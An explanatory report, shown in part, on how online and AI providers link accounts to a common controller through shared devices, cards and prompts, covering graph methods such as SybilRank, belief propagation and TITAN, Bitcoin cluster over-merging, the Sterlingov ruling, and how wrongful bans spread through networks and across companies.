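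Mistakes are also common in prompts. Li and colleagues found at least one spelling error in 55.2% of the prompts they studied, and in 96.7% of those written for specific applications. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the accounts share the *same* error and how many other people's prompts contain it. Several shared errors in one passage should not count as independent coincidences, because someone who copies the passage copies all of them.

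An investigator can begin by searching for the shared prompt in public code and on the web. If it turns up there, its use by several accounts is weak evidence that the same person or group controls them. If it doesn't, the users may still have got it from a source the search can't reach, such as an employer's internal library or a paid collection of prompts. Basmov and colleagues note that their data leaves out companies' private code. Copying is a less likely explanation when the same error appears in text the users must have written themselves, such as their follow-up questions.

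### Which links predicted fraud at Alibaba

*Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of link using real accounts. The researchers worked for Ant Financial, which runs the payment service Alipay, and studied insurance that reimburses Alibaba's shoppers for return postage. Fraudsters got discounts from delivery firms and then claimed the full price.

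The researchers built three networks. The first linked accounts to the devices their users had logged in from, and had about 3 million nodes (accounts and devices) and 6 million connections. The second linked accounts that had exchanged money, and had 2 million accounts and 2 million connections. The third linked friends on Alipay, and had 8 million accounts and 11 million friendships.

They then checked which accounts were close to fraudulent ones in each network. Fraudulent accounts clustered in the device network, so the researchers chose that one for their detection system. Campo and Antonio call this tendency of like to connect with like homophily, and describe it as a basic idea in network-based fraud detection. A likely reason for the difference between the networks is that honest people befriend and pay many others but let few of them log in on their phones, which gives device sharing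 a low *u* in Fellegi and Sunter's terms.

Whether the links helped depended on the method. The researchers scored each method by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. A standard classifier that used 50 facts about each account, such as its recent claims and purchases, scored 0.547. Adding a numerical description of each account's position in the network lowered the score to 0.535. A neural network that combined the facts about each account with those about its neighbours scored 0.623.

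These scores are only a rough guide to real fraud because they measure agreement with an older, rule-based system, which flagged accounts with much more certainty than it passed them. The manual checks are more informative. Each month, an insurance professional examined 300 randomly chosen accounts that the new system had flagged, and more than 80% were fraudulent. The system also covered 44% more suspicious accounts than the old rules, which is a useful improvement. But up to 60 of the 300 accounts checked each month were not confirmed as fraud, even though device links worked comparatively well in this setting.

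The result may not carry over exactly to AI services. All the accounts had recently filed an insurance claim, so fraud was probably more common among them than among an AI provider's customers. The same device link would leave more doubt where abuse was rarer. The researchers also gave no F1 scores for the friendship and payment networks, so it is unclear how much worse those would have done.

### From a common controller to abuse

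Even if a provider were certain that one person controlled two accounts, it would not know whether the person had used both for abuse. People keep separate accounts for work and private life, so someone who runs an influence operation may also have an account for recipes and tax questions.

Suppose the controller in the invented example used 20 of the 29 siblings for the operation and the other nine for ordinary purposes. Of the 8.7 siblings that share the private card, six would be abusive on average. The chance that a matching account had been used for abuse would therefore be 6 out of 8.9, or 67%, although the chance that it had the same controller would still be 98%. In general, if the strangers are innocent,

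P(abuse) = P(same controller) × P(abuse, given the same controller).

Even the 67% figure holds only if the card is equally likely to be used for both kinds of account. It would be lower still if the controller kept a personal card for ordinary work and used virtual cards for the operation.

The controller is still to blame for the operation, and a provider that bans the person may have reason to close all 30 accounts. But if the provider describes all of them as part of the operation, it exaggerates the operation's size and may falsely accuse other people, such as a relative or colleague who also uses one of the nine ordinary accounts.

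The British justice system separates linking records from making decisions about people. Its linking software, Splink, can find the probation records of someone due in court, but the Ministry of Justice says the software does not directly make decisions about individuals. If it links the wrong records, staff can enter a correction that stops the mistake from recurring.

To find out whether a linked account was used for abuse, a provider has to look at what its user did. At Alibaba, the most valuable information came from the account's own shopping history. If someone had spent a lot over the past year, the researchers were confident that they were not a fraudster, whatever devices the account had shared. An AI provider has an even more direct record, because it can check whether the linked account's prompts relate to the operation.

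## How does suspicion spread through a network of accounts?

The example of the two cards compared each account directly with the seed, but some of a controller's accounts may have nothing in common with the seed. One account may share the seed's card, and another may share only an address with that account. To find both, a provider has to follow the chain of links and decide how much suspicion to pass on at each step. Engineers call this propagation, and many also call the methods "guilt by association" without meaning it as criticism. The best-documented systems come from social networks and security companies.

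### Accounts as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A provider can represent every account and every shared feature as a node, and draw an edge from each account to each of its features. Two accounts that used the same card are then two steps apart, linked through the card. The provider could also join accounts directly, but linking 1,000 accounts that share an address would then take 499,500 edges instead of 1,000. The small examples below join accounts directly to keep the arithmetic short.

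Spreading suspicion through a network assumes homophily, the tendency of linked accounts to be alike. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (Akoglu, Tong and Koutra, 2014) gives two reasons to expect homophily among fraudsters. Some work together in organised groups, and others learn the method from people they know.

In the survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (2025), Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan measure homophily as the share of edges that join two accounts of the same kind, fake with fake or real with real. This number can mislead when abuse is rare. If 1% of accounts are abusive and links form at random, about 98% of edges still join accounts of the same kind, because nearly all of them join two innocent accounts. A more informative measure is the share of abusers' neighbours who are also abusive, compared with the base rate.

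Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, tested the assumption another way at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. They simulated random walks from friend to friend and counted the steps until the starting point hardly affected where a walk ended up. In 25 large communities, walks from ordinary users mostly took fewer than 100 steps, while walks from fake accounts took far more. This suggests that the fakes had few friendships with ordinary users. However, the researchers had found these fakes with a system that looks for this kind of isolation, so the test could not show how many fakes were better connected.

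The assumption did much worse on Renren, a Chinese social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied Renren's fake accounts, and according to Cao and colleagues, 70% of the fakes that Yang's group detected had no connection to another fake. Tuenti admitted new users only by invitation, so every fake there had at least one connection, to whoever had invited it.

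AI providers also have to deal with links that form without users' consent. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan point out that a fake account can send friend requests, but the recipient decides whether to accept. Sharing an IP address requires no such agreement, so an abuser who picks a popular VPN becomes linked to all its other customers at once.

Websites pose a similar problem, because hosting companies put unrelated sites on one address. In *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, Khalil, Guan and colleagues (2017) used shared addresses to look for malicious sites. They first dropped every address with more than 1,500 domains, which in one week's data removed 292 addresses, or 0.05% of the total. They then trained a classifier to separate addresses with a single owner from those open to the public, and treated sharing a single-owner address as a stronger link than sharing a public one.

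### Connected components

The simplest way to follow links is to put all connected accounts into one cluster, which mathematicians call a connected component. A program starts from the seed, adds every account linked to it, then every account linked to those, and so on until it finds no more.

Suppose account A shares a card with B, B shares an address with C, and C shares a prompt template with D. If A is the seed, the cluster contains all four accounts, and D belongs to it as fully as B does, although D has nothing in common with A. One bad link can also join two strangers' clusters, so the method's reliability depends on the rule for which links count.

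Facebook used a strict rule in SynchroTrap, a system that Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built with two of its engineers. It compared actions such as liking a page or uploading a photo. Two actions matched if they involved the same page or network address, for example, and took place within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts was

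similarity = matches / (first account's actions + second account's actions − matches).

If two accounts each performed ten actions and eight of them matched, their similarity would be 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap discarded pairs below a threshold, which Facebook keeps confidential, and treated each connected group of the remaining accounts as a cluster.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security team inspected random samples and confirmed that 99.0% of the accounts flagged for liking pages were malicious, as were 99.7% of those flagged for following Instagram users and every sampled account in three other categories. The paper does not give the sample sizes. If 1% of the 730,000 accounts flagged for liking pages were mistakes, about 7,300 accounts would have been wrongly flagged.

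Some of this accuracy came from discarding small clusters. The security team knew from experience that almost all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious, so it set the minimum size at 200. An AI provider that copied this rule would have missed the 29 accounts in Gaibandha.

A malicious account could also have an innocent owner. Among the accounts caught installing rogue apps, attackers had taken over 42.9% with malware and 21.4% by tricking their owners. Only 28.6% were fakes. Facebook allowed for this by giving suspected accounts a test, such as a CAPTCHA, and cancelling only the actions that matched those of the rest of the cluster.

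*Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), @Scale's summary of a talk about LinkedIn's system, describes one stage that groups accounts with shared characteristics and another that classifies each cluster as benign or malicious. A provider needs the second stage because accounts belonging to a family or company can form a benign cluster.

### Random walk with restart

A random walk lets suspicion fade with distance. Imagine a walker who starts at the seed and repeatedly follows a random link to a neighbouring account. Before each step there is a fixed chance that the walker jumps back to the seed instead. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

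*r* = α*e* + (1 − α)*Wr*.

Here *r* is the list of scores, one for each account, *e* is a list with a 1 for the seed and a 0 for every other account, and α is the chance of jumping back to the seed. *W* is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the chance that a walker who follows a link from account *j* arrives at account *i*. If *j* has two links, that chance is one half for each neighbour.

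For the line of four accounts with α = 0.5, the equation becomes

A = 0.5 + 0.25B

B = 0.5A + 0.25C

C = 0.25B + 0.5D

D = 0.25C.

Only a quarter of B's score goes to A because the walker follows a link half the time, and half of those moves from B lead to A. Solving from the bottom up gives 0.578 for A, 0.311 for B, 0.089 for C and 0.022 for D. D has about a fourteenth of B's score, whereas the connected-component method treated them alike.

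The scores add up to 1, so they can't be separate probabilities of guilt. If the provider found ten more accounts linked to B, B's other neighbours would get lower scores even though the provider had learned nothing in their favour.

The scores also depend on how often the walker restarts. With α = 0.15, the banned account A would score 0.302 and its neighbour B would score 0.358. A would rank below B because B has two links and A has one. Dividing each score by the account's number of links corrects this, giving 0.302 for A and 0.179 for B.

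### SybilRank at Tuenti

SybilRank, the system that Cao and colleagues built for Tuenti, makes the same correction but spreads trust instead of suspicion. It starts from accounts that a person has checked and found to be real. At each step, it divides every account's trust equally among that account's friends. It stops after a small number of steps, before much trust passes through the few friendships between real users and fakes. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts from most to least trusted.

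Its walks never restart, because the researchers found that jumping back to the trusted accounts gave too much trust to any fake close to them. Similarly, restarting from a banned account gives the highest suspicion to its nearest neighbours. That helps if the neighbours are siblings, but an innocent flatmate can then rank as more suspicious than a sibling three links away.

The researchers ran SybilRank on Tuenti's 11 million users in August 2011 and inspected samples by hand. The 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were all fake. They then checked 100 random accounts from each group of 50,000, starting from the bottom. Every account sampled from the lowest 50,000 was fake, and so were about 90% of those sampled from the lowest 200,000. Above that point, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

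This was much better than user reports, only about 5% of which led Tuenti's staff to a fake account. The researchers estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours using reports. But if Tuenti had suspended all 200,000 accounts without inspecting them, it would have removed about 20,000 real users. Cao and colleagues concluded that no point in the list separated the fakes from everyone else, and that people still had to inspect the accounts.

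New users have few friends, which makes them look like fakes, so the researchers set very recent accounts aside.

SybilRank did much worse in a later comparison at Tuenti. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro, a rival system that predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, had up to ten times SybilRank's precision. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been about 10% or less where the gap was widest. We therefore can't assume that SybilRank will always match its earlier 90% precision, even on the same social network.

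### Belief propagation

Belief propagation estimates the probability that each account is abusive. The starting belief φᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that account *i* is in state *x*ᵢ, abusive or innocent, ignoring its neighbours. The edge potential ψᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) measures how compatible two states are on linked accounts. It might be 0.8 if the states match and 0.2 if they differ.

The program then calculates "messages" along the links. Choo, Nabeel and colleagues (2019), in *DeviceWatch*, write the message from account *i* to account *j* as

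*m*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ) = Σ φᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ψᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ∏ *m*ₖᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

The sum runs over both possible states of *i*, and the product runs over all of *i*'s neighbours *k* except *j*. For each state, the program multiplies *i*'s starting belief in that state by the messages from *i*'s other neighbours and by how well the state goes with *j*'s, then adds the two results. It leaves out *j*'s own message so that *j*'s suspicion doesn't return to it as fresh evidence. Once the messages stop changing, the program multiplies each account's starting belief by all its incoming messages and rescales the results to add up to 1.

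Suppose accounts A, B, C and D are linked in a chain, A is certainly abusive, and the others each start at 0.5. If the edge potentials are 0.8 for linked accounts of the same type and 0.2 for those of different types, the message from A raises B's score to 0.8. C's score is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and the same calculation gives D a score of 0.608. These scores would be probabilities if half of all accounts were abusive.

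If the provider instead started B, C and D at one in 10,000, B would also end at about one in 10,000. The link to A would multiply B's odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or four, but the link to C, whom the provider presumes innocent, would divide them by about four. The 80% therefore came mostly from the starting value. A much stronger link, such as a shared private card, could still make B a serious suspect. Choo and colleagues also start unknown devices at 0.5, which is convenient for ranking but makes the output a poor guide to how many accusations would be right.

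Loops cause another problem. If two accounts share both a card and an address, two paths connect them, and the program treats the paths as independent evidence. That repeats the mistake of counting a flatmate's card and address separately. Khalil and colleagues note that on graphs with loops the messages may never settle, although in practice the method usually gives reasonably accurate results.

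Security companies have applied belief propagation to very large graphs. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes how the antivirus company Symantec estimated the reputation of every file in a graph of a billion nodes, built from 60 terabytes of data. According to *Guilt by Association*, Symantec's later system, Aesop, identified 79% of malicious files and 99% of benign ones more than a week before Symantec labelled them. The later labels could not have influenced the scores, though the same company supplied both. An error about a file also matters less than one about a person, who may lose access to their work.

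The choice of link can matter more than the algorithm. Choo and colleagues looked for compromised phones among about 250,000 devices on a Chinese mobile network. When they linked phones by the names of their apps, a compromised phone ranked above a clean one nearly 98% of the time. When they linked phones only by the addresses of the servers the phones contacted, the same method produced many false positives.

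### Deep Entity Classification and TITAN

Facebook later combined links with machine learning in Deep Entity Classification, which classified an account partly by what it was connected to. Simpler models caught millions of fakes at sign-up, and the new system handled harder cases. VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019) reports that it reduced abusive accounts by 20% in two years. That figure came from Facebook, at the company's own conference, and does not show how many real users lost their accounts. Xu, Goossen and colleagues later presented the system to security researchers in *Deep Entity Classification* (2021). All of them worked at Facebook, and three were also at universities.

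Microsoft's TITAN scores network addresses, files, emails and other traces of cyberattacks. It uses label propagation, a simpler relative of belief propagation (Freitas and Gharib, 2024, *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*). Items scoring at least 0.9 count as malicious, those scoring 0.1 or less count as benign, and these scores stay fixed. TITAN repeatedly sets every other item's score to the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.

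In the line of four accounts, if A is fixed at 1 and nobody is known to be innocent, this method would eventually give B, C and D a score of 1 as well. If D were known to be innocent and fixed at 0, B would settle at 2/3 and C at 1/3. Distance alone does not stop suspicion from spreading, so the method needs many nodes that are known to be harmless. TITAN has many, since on average 58% of the items it scores start as benign, 39% as unknown and 3% as malicious.

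Its links also expire. In the published settings, the link between a security alert and a network address weakens steadily and disappears after 12 hours, while the link to a file lasts a week. An AI provider also has reason to drop links to addresses quickly, since a mobile company may give an abuser's address to another customer the next day.

Freitas and Gharib tested TITAN in 12 regions on items whose labels they had hidden from it. For each region, they calculated F1 scores separately for malicious and benign items and averaged the two. The resulting scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, with an average of 0.89 across regions. Some of the labels came from experts and customers. Others came from Microsoft's own automatic scoring, which counts, for example, how many organisations and security products have flagged an item, so for those items the test measured agreement between two Microsoft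 systems.

Microsoft also reports 99% precision when its security platform used TITAN to interrupt attacks automatically, based on customers' feedback and its experts' review of thousands of incidents. This is better evidence, but it covers only the cases in which the platform acted, so the figure may not hold for the millions of items TITAN rates as high-risk each week.

### What a score means

The same line of accounts gets very different scores from different methods:

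| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected component | in cluster | in cluster | in cluster | in cluster |
| Random walk, α = 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.311 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| Belief propagation, unknown accounts start at 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.608 |
| Label propagation, nobody known to be innocent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Account D's score ranges from 0.022 to 1 across the rows, though the facts about D are the same in each. Reviewers can use raw scores to decide which accounts to look at first. They can treat a score as a probability of guilt only after the scores have been calibrated, which means adjusting them until, for example, about 80% of the accounts with a score of 0.8 turn out to be abusive.

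TITAN calibrates its scores with temperature scaling. The program divides the raw scores for "malicious" and "benign" by a number *T*, converts the results into probabilities, and chooses the *T* that best fits a set of labelled items it has held back. The average *T* was 0.26, which would turn a raw score of 0.6 into about 0.68. This calibration doesn't change the order of the items, so it can't correct a method that ranks the wrong accounts first.

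The researchers at Tuenti got much of the same benefit from their samples. An account among the 50,000 lowest-scoring was probably fake, while one ranked a little above the lowest 200,000 was about equally likely to be fake or real. An AI provider could also have people check random accounts at each score level, but it would have to repeat the checks as abusers changed their habits.

Calibration also depends on the labels. Akoglu and colleagues warn that human judgements of complicated cases are unreliable, and mention that experienced radiologists contradicted themselves on 20% of chest X-rays when they saw the same image again. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan say that research on fake accounts often assumes that accounts deleted after some time were fake and those still active are real. If an AI provider used its own past bans as labels, every customer it had banned by mistake would count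 as a correct ban.

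## How do mistakes spread through the same network?

A wrong link does more harm in a network than in a comparison of two accounts, because the provider then follows the wrong account's links to other accounts. If it mistakes a stranger for the person behind the seed account, it may also add the accounts of the stranger's family, colleagues and clients to the network.

### Long chains

Suppose each link in a chain has a 90% chance of being right, meaning that the two accounts it joins have the same controller, and suppose mistakes are independent. The chance that every link is right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for two links and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for five. A reviewer who knows that each link is 90% reliable may not notice that the account at the far end of the five-link chain has about a two-in-five chance of belonging to someone else. To be 90% sure of that account, each link would need to be right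 about 98% of the time.

Networks also branch, so most of the accounts a provider reaches are far from the seed. If every account leads to three new ones, a provider that follows links five steps out collects 363 accounts, 243 of them at the fifth step. On average, 137 of the 363 would belong to strangers.

Mistakes are often correlated. If all five links in a chain depend on the same VPN, they will tend to be right or wrong together. The whole chain may then be right more than 59% of the time, but when it is wrong, nearly all its accounts may belong to strangers.

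### When false links join everything

Over-merging means mistakenly joining accounts of different controllers into one cluster. A few false links produce a few mixed clusters, which staff can find and separate. But past a certain number of false links, the mixed clusters merge into a single huge one. Around 1960, the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi calculated this threshold for links that fall at random.

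Start with clusters that are all correct. Let *c* be the average number of false links that touch a cluster, and let *S* be the share of clusters that end up in the largest one. A cluster stays out of the largest one only if none of its false links leads there. It has *cS* such links on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−*cS*). The share of clusters left outside is 1 − *S*, so

*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*).

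If *c* is 1 or less, the only solution is *S* = 0, so the largest cluster is a negligible part of the whole. As *c* increases above 1, *S* rises steeply, to about 18% at *c* = 1.1, 58% at *c* = 1.5 and 80% at *c* = 2.

On a large service, a tiny error rate can reach the threshold. Suppose 10 million accounts all belong to different people, so every cluster should contain one account. They form about 50 trillion pairs. A rule that falsely matches one pair in 10 million creates 5 million false links, and since each link touches two accounts, the average account has one false link. In a test on a few thousand pairs, the same rule would probably make no mistakes.

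A rule can also become dangerous as the service grows. With 5 million accounts, this rule would give a *c* of 0.5, and the provider would see only small mixed clusters, although about 39% of accounts would have a false link to at least one stranger. With 15 million accounts, *c* would be 1.5, and the largest cluster would contain 58% of all customers.

Hubs can create large clusters even when *c* is well below the threshold. If 1,000 strangers use one VPN address, they form a cluster of 1,000, although *c* for 10 million accounts is only about 0.1. Customers who use several such addresses then join these clusters together.

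### How Bitcoin clusters collapsed

Researchers who trace payments in Bitcoin, a digital currency, have seen this kind of collapse in real data. A Bitcoin user can hold money at any number of addresses, and a public ledger called the blockchain records every payment without names. Analysts usually assume that addresses that fund the same transaction have one owner, because spending from each address requires its secret key. They call this the multi-input or co-spend rule.

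Grouping addresses that pay jointly misses those that never do, so analysts also look for change from payments. A Bitcoin transaction spends the whole of each sum it draws on and returns the surplus to the sender as change, often at a new address. An analyst who can tell the change from the payment can add the new address to the sender's cluster. A wrong guess merges the sender with the recipient.

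A rule that researchers proposed in 2013 treated a Bitcoin address as change if it had been used only once. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) applied the rule to transactions up to June 2021 and got one cluster of 298.4 million addresses. This cluster merged 177 clusters already labeled as separate businesses, such as exchanges and gambling sites. The 2013 researchers had warned that people would need to correct the rule's results by hand.

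Möser and Narayanan then trained a classifier on 35.26 million transactions in which later spending had revealed which output was the change. At a strict setting, it misclassified a payment as change only 0.044% of the time. But when they used its predictions to merge clusters, they got one cluster of 223.9 million addresses, which contained 113 of the 273 named businesses.

The formula for random links would not have predicted this. At that error rate, the roughly 300 million classified transactions would produce about 130,000 false links among some 40 million clusters, so *c* would be less than 0.01. But the false links were not random, because customers of one big exchange constantly pay customers of another, which gives the classifier many chances to make the single mistake that merges the two. An AI provider therefore can't assume that a low average number of false links makes it safe.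 It has to check its largest clusters especially closely, such as those of big companies and popular resellers.

To fix this, Möser and Narayanan also used evidence against merges. If the classifier gave an address less than a 1% chance of being change, the program recorded that payer and payee were different and blocked any later merge of the two. This blocked 413,608 merges and left only seven cases in which two named businesses shared a cluster. They accepted that it would also block some correct merges. The threshold still mattered, because the seven cases rose to 12 when they allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%, and to 60 at 1%.

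*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) describes a simpler warning sign. Under the multi-input rule, a large cluster normally grows by absorbing small ones, so a merger of two large clusters may indicate a false link. An AI provider could hold such mergers until someone has reviewed them. There should be few enough that this takes little work.

### The Sterlingov ruling

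In 2024, a US court had to decide whether a jury could hear evidence based on Bitcoin clusters. In *United States v. Sterlingov*, prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from. Their experts had used Reactor, a program made by Chainalysis, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to the service. The defence called the program "junk science" and said it had no known error rate.

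The judge admitted the evidence. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) reports that a cooperating defendant checked clustered addresses and found 99.9146% correct. If the same rate applied to Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of its 900,000 addresses would be wrong. An FBI analyst also testified that when investigators subpoenaed exchanges, the exchanges' records consistently matched Chainalysis's attributions. This is good evidence because the exchanges knew who their customers were without using Chainalysis's software.

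Other parts of the case for Reactor were weaker. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) reports that the FBI traced five of the mixer's addresses by hand and that Reactor had found four of them. That fits the claim that the program is cautious, but five addresses are too few to measure an error rate. Chainalysis did not record its false positives, and one expert said she did not know of any. Her statement would carry more weight if someone had systematically looked for them. The defence's expert agreed that the co-spend rule was highly reliable, but called Reactor's other main method, which groups addresses by patterns of behaviour, "error-prone". The judge doubted this criticism because the expert's employer was developing a rival version.

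An appeals court upheld the jury's conviction of Sterlingov and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. But prosecutors also had forum posts, an analysis of IP addresses and material found in his possession, so the ruling doesn't support a provider that bans someone only for belonging to a cluster.

When police seize a service's servers, researchers can test attributions more strictly, because the records show which addresses the service controlled. Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025), in *Ghost Clusters*, checked Chainalysis's attributions against data seized from BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent to these records would be a proxy reseller's customer list.

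### Wrong seeds

Even accurate links lead to innocent people if the seed account's owner is innocent, which can easily happen when criminals use someone else's account. Anthropic reports that proxy services often run on API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. If a provider used the account of a company whose keys were stolen as a seed, the links would lead to that company's staff and contractors.

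The mistake grows if each newly banned account becomes a seed in turn. For example, ten innocent colleagues might share an office address and a company card, so that each account is linked to the other nine. Suppose the provider has banned two of them by mistake, and it bans any account if at least 20% of its neighbours are banned. Each of the other eight has two banned neighbours out of nine, or 22%, so the provider bans them all.

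Now all nine neighbours of each of the ten accounts are banned. If one of the first two people appeals, a reviewer who looks at the network will see a score of 100%, up from 11% before the other bans. The evidence against this person now seems overwhelming, although nobody in the office has done anything in the meantime.

An audit can make the same mistake. Suppose the provider tests its system by hiding the label of one banned account at a time and checking whether the system would ban it again. The system would ban all ten again, so the provider would record a precision of 100% for this office when the true figure is zero.

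How people react to a wrongful ban can add to the false evidence. A banned designer with a deadline may open a second account with the same card, which a provider could easily mistake for an abuser trying to get back in. If the provider then treats the second account as a seed too, it has two seeds that were never involved in abuse.

To break the loop, a provider needs labels that don't come from the network. Staff could review a random sample of bans by looking only at what each user did, without seeing the links or the score. The provider could also wait for a reviewer to confirm abuse in an account itself before using that account as a seed. Either rule would have stopped the spread in the office, but would also have taken reviewers' time and slowed bans when the first suspicion was right.

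### Errors that cross companies

Companies also pass suspicion to each other by sharing indicators, which are technical details such as domain names, network addresses and email addresses that they associate with abuse. They share these because one company may see only part of a network. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that the resellers behind distillation attacks spread their traffic over its own service and third-party cloud platforms.

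The operators of the dating-app fraud divided the work in a similar way. They used Claude for the invented personas' conversations, another company's small model to suggest replies for paid workers, and an image-editing model for the profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other labs involved, but it does not say what those labs checked before they acted. It also published the address of the operation's proxy server, noting that it had observed the address in April 2026. By the time the report came out in September, someone else could have been renting the server, and a company that blocked the address without checking could have blocked that person instead.

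The technology industry has an older arrangement for child safety called Lantern. The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against child sexual abuse online, runs the programme, and members use it to share signals such as email addresses and usernames from accounts that broke their rules. The Tech Coalition describes a signal as a clue, not proof. A company that receives one is supposed to look for matching accounts on its own service, review what their users did there and apply its own policies.

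This second review matters because without it, recipients copy the sender's mistakes. If five companies automatically ban every match, a person can lose access to six services, including the sender's, because of one wrong indicator. The bans may then look like independent evidence against that person. Suppose company A sends an email address to company B, which bans the matching account and reports the address to company C. If A also reports the address to C, C may think that two companies caught the same person independently, when B only acted on A's report.

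Companies can prevent this by recording where each indicator came from and whether the recipient found any abuse of its own. They also need a way to withdraw indicators. If A reverses its ban but doesn't tell B and C, the customer may have to appeal to companies that never had any evidence and can't explain the accusation. A proper review takes time, and the delay may be serious if the indicator concerns a child in danger or an attack in progress, so in those cases a company could briefly restrict the account while it checks.

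### Alibaba's shared accounts

Correctly linking a group of accounts can still lead to a wrong accusation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would be wrong to blame Alibaba for all of the traffic.

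The accounts in the pool do belong together, but competing companies used them. An investigator who had traced a few requests to Alibaba might have attributed the whole pool to it, blaming Alibaba for its competitors' requests and hiding the competitors' part in the abuse.

The mistake matters less when Anthropic bans accounts than when it accuses a company. The accounts were fraudulent whoever used them, so Anthropic could close them without deciding which company had sent each request. The main exception would be an account stolen from a real customer. But Anthropic has to attribute individual requests to a company before it can publicly name that company or say how much it took.

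Published totals depend on Anthropic's judgement of which requests in a shared pool were Alibaba's. In a letter to US officials, Anthropic mentioned nearly 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic's September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two totals don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods.

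The prompts could point to people who had never used Claude. Xiaomi took conversations that customers had held with its own models and replayed them to Claude through more than 1,500 accounts. The conversations contained the names and contact details of hundreds of people. A system that identified users from what they wrote might have mistaken one of Xiaomi's customers for the person behind a fraudulent account.

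Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts' activity to a specific organisation instead of banning the accounts one by one. That makes sense against an opponent that has a second pool of accounts ready, but it also makes an error more harmful, because one wrong attribution can affect every decision the provider makes about the group.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove hubs, as Khalil and colleagues did when they dropped every address with more than 1,500 domains. This prevents the largest false clusters with little effort. But an abuser whose accounts have only a popular VPN in common will then escape linking, and a cut-off of 1,500 would not stop 40 strangers in a shared office from being linked.

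A provider can instead keep every link and give more weight to rare ones, as Fellegi and Sunter did with surnames. This is most likely to harm families, flatmates and small firms, because their shared cards and addresses are rare too.

Limiting how many links a provider follows can greatly reduce the number of strangers' accounts it collects. In the branching example, a provider that stopped after two links would collect 12 accounts instead of 363, and the number belonging to strangers would fall from 137 to about two. But it would also miss about 216 of the controller's accounts, the ones that are hardest to find.

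Letting old links expire, as Microsoft's TITAN does, protects people who inherit an abuser's address. But an abuser can also leave an account unused until its links expire, so a provider might keep links through a private card longer than links through an address.

The blocked merges in Bitcoin suggest another safeguard. A provider could record signs that two accounts have *different* controllers, such as separately verified identities, and require strong evidence before merging them. This would sometimes keep one abuser's accounts separate, since abusers can buy or borrow identities.

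The most reliable protection is to require independent evidence of abuse for each account before banning it. Suppose the controller in the branching example has used all 226 of their accounts for abuse. The provider reviews all 363 accounts, and its review catches 90% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It would ban about 203 of the controller's accounts and one or two strangers' accounts. It would miss about 23 abusive accounts, and staff would have to do 363 reviews.

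This requirement is hardest to meet when the abuse is visible only across accounts, as it was in the spam network that Anthropic found in 2024. A reviewer who required an offending conversation would have cleared every account in that network. But a reviewer can still check whether each account took part in the pattern, for instance by sending some of the near-identical prompts. This check would clear an account that shares an address with the spammers but never sent such a prompt.

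## What has linking found in influence operations and weapons-related research?

Most of the public evidence about account linking on AI services comes from threat reports, in which providers describe operations they have shut down and chosen to publicize. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. The report covers nine influence operations and five biology cases from about eight months. By comparison, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 alone.

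A link that leads to an innocent person is unlikely to become a case study. The published cases would look the same whether investigators followed ten links or a thousand to find the nine influence operations. These cases can show that a kind of link has worked at least once, but nobody can calculate its precision from them.

### Seventy news sites and an advertising agency

For the 70 or so fabricated news sites, the main link was between the websites and an account rather than between accounts. The sites posed as local newsrooms with invented journalists and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced the Claude account behind their shared deployment to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

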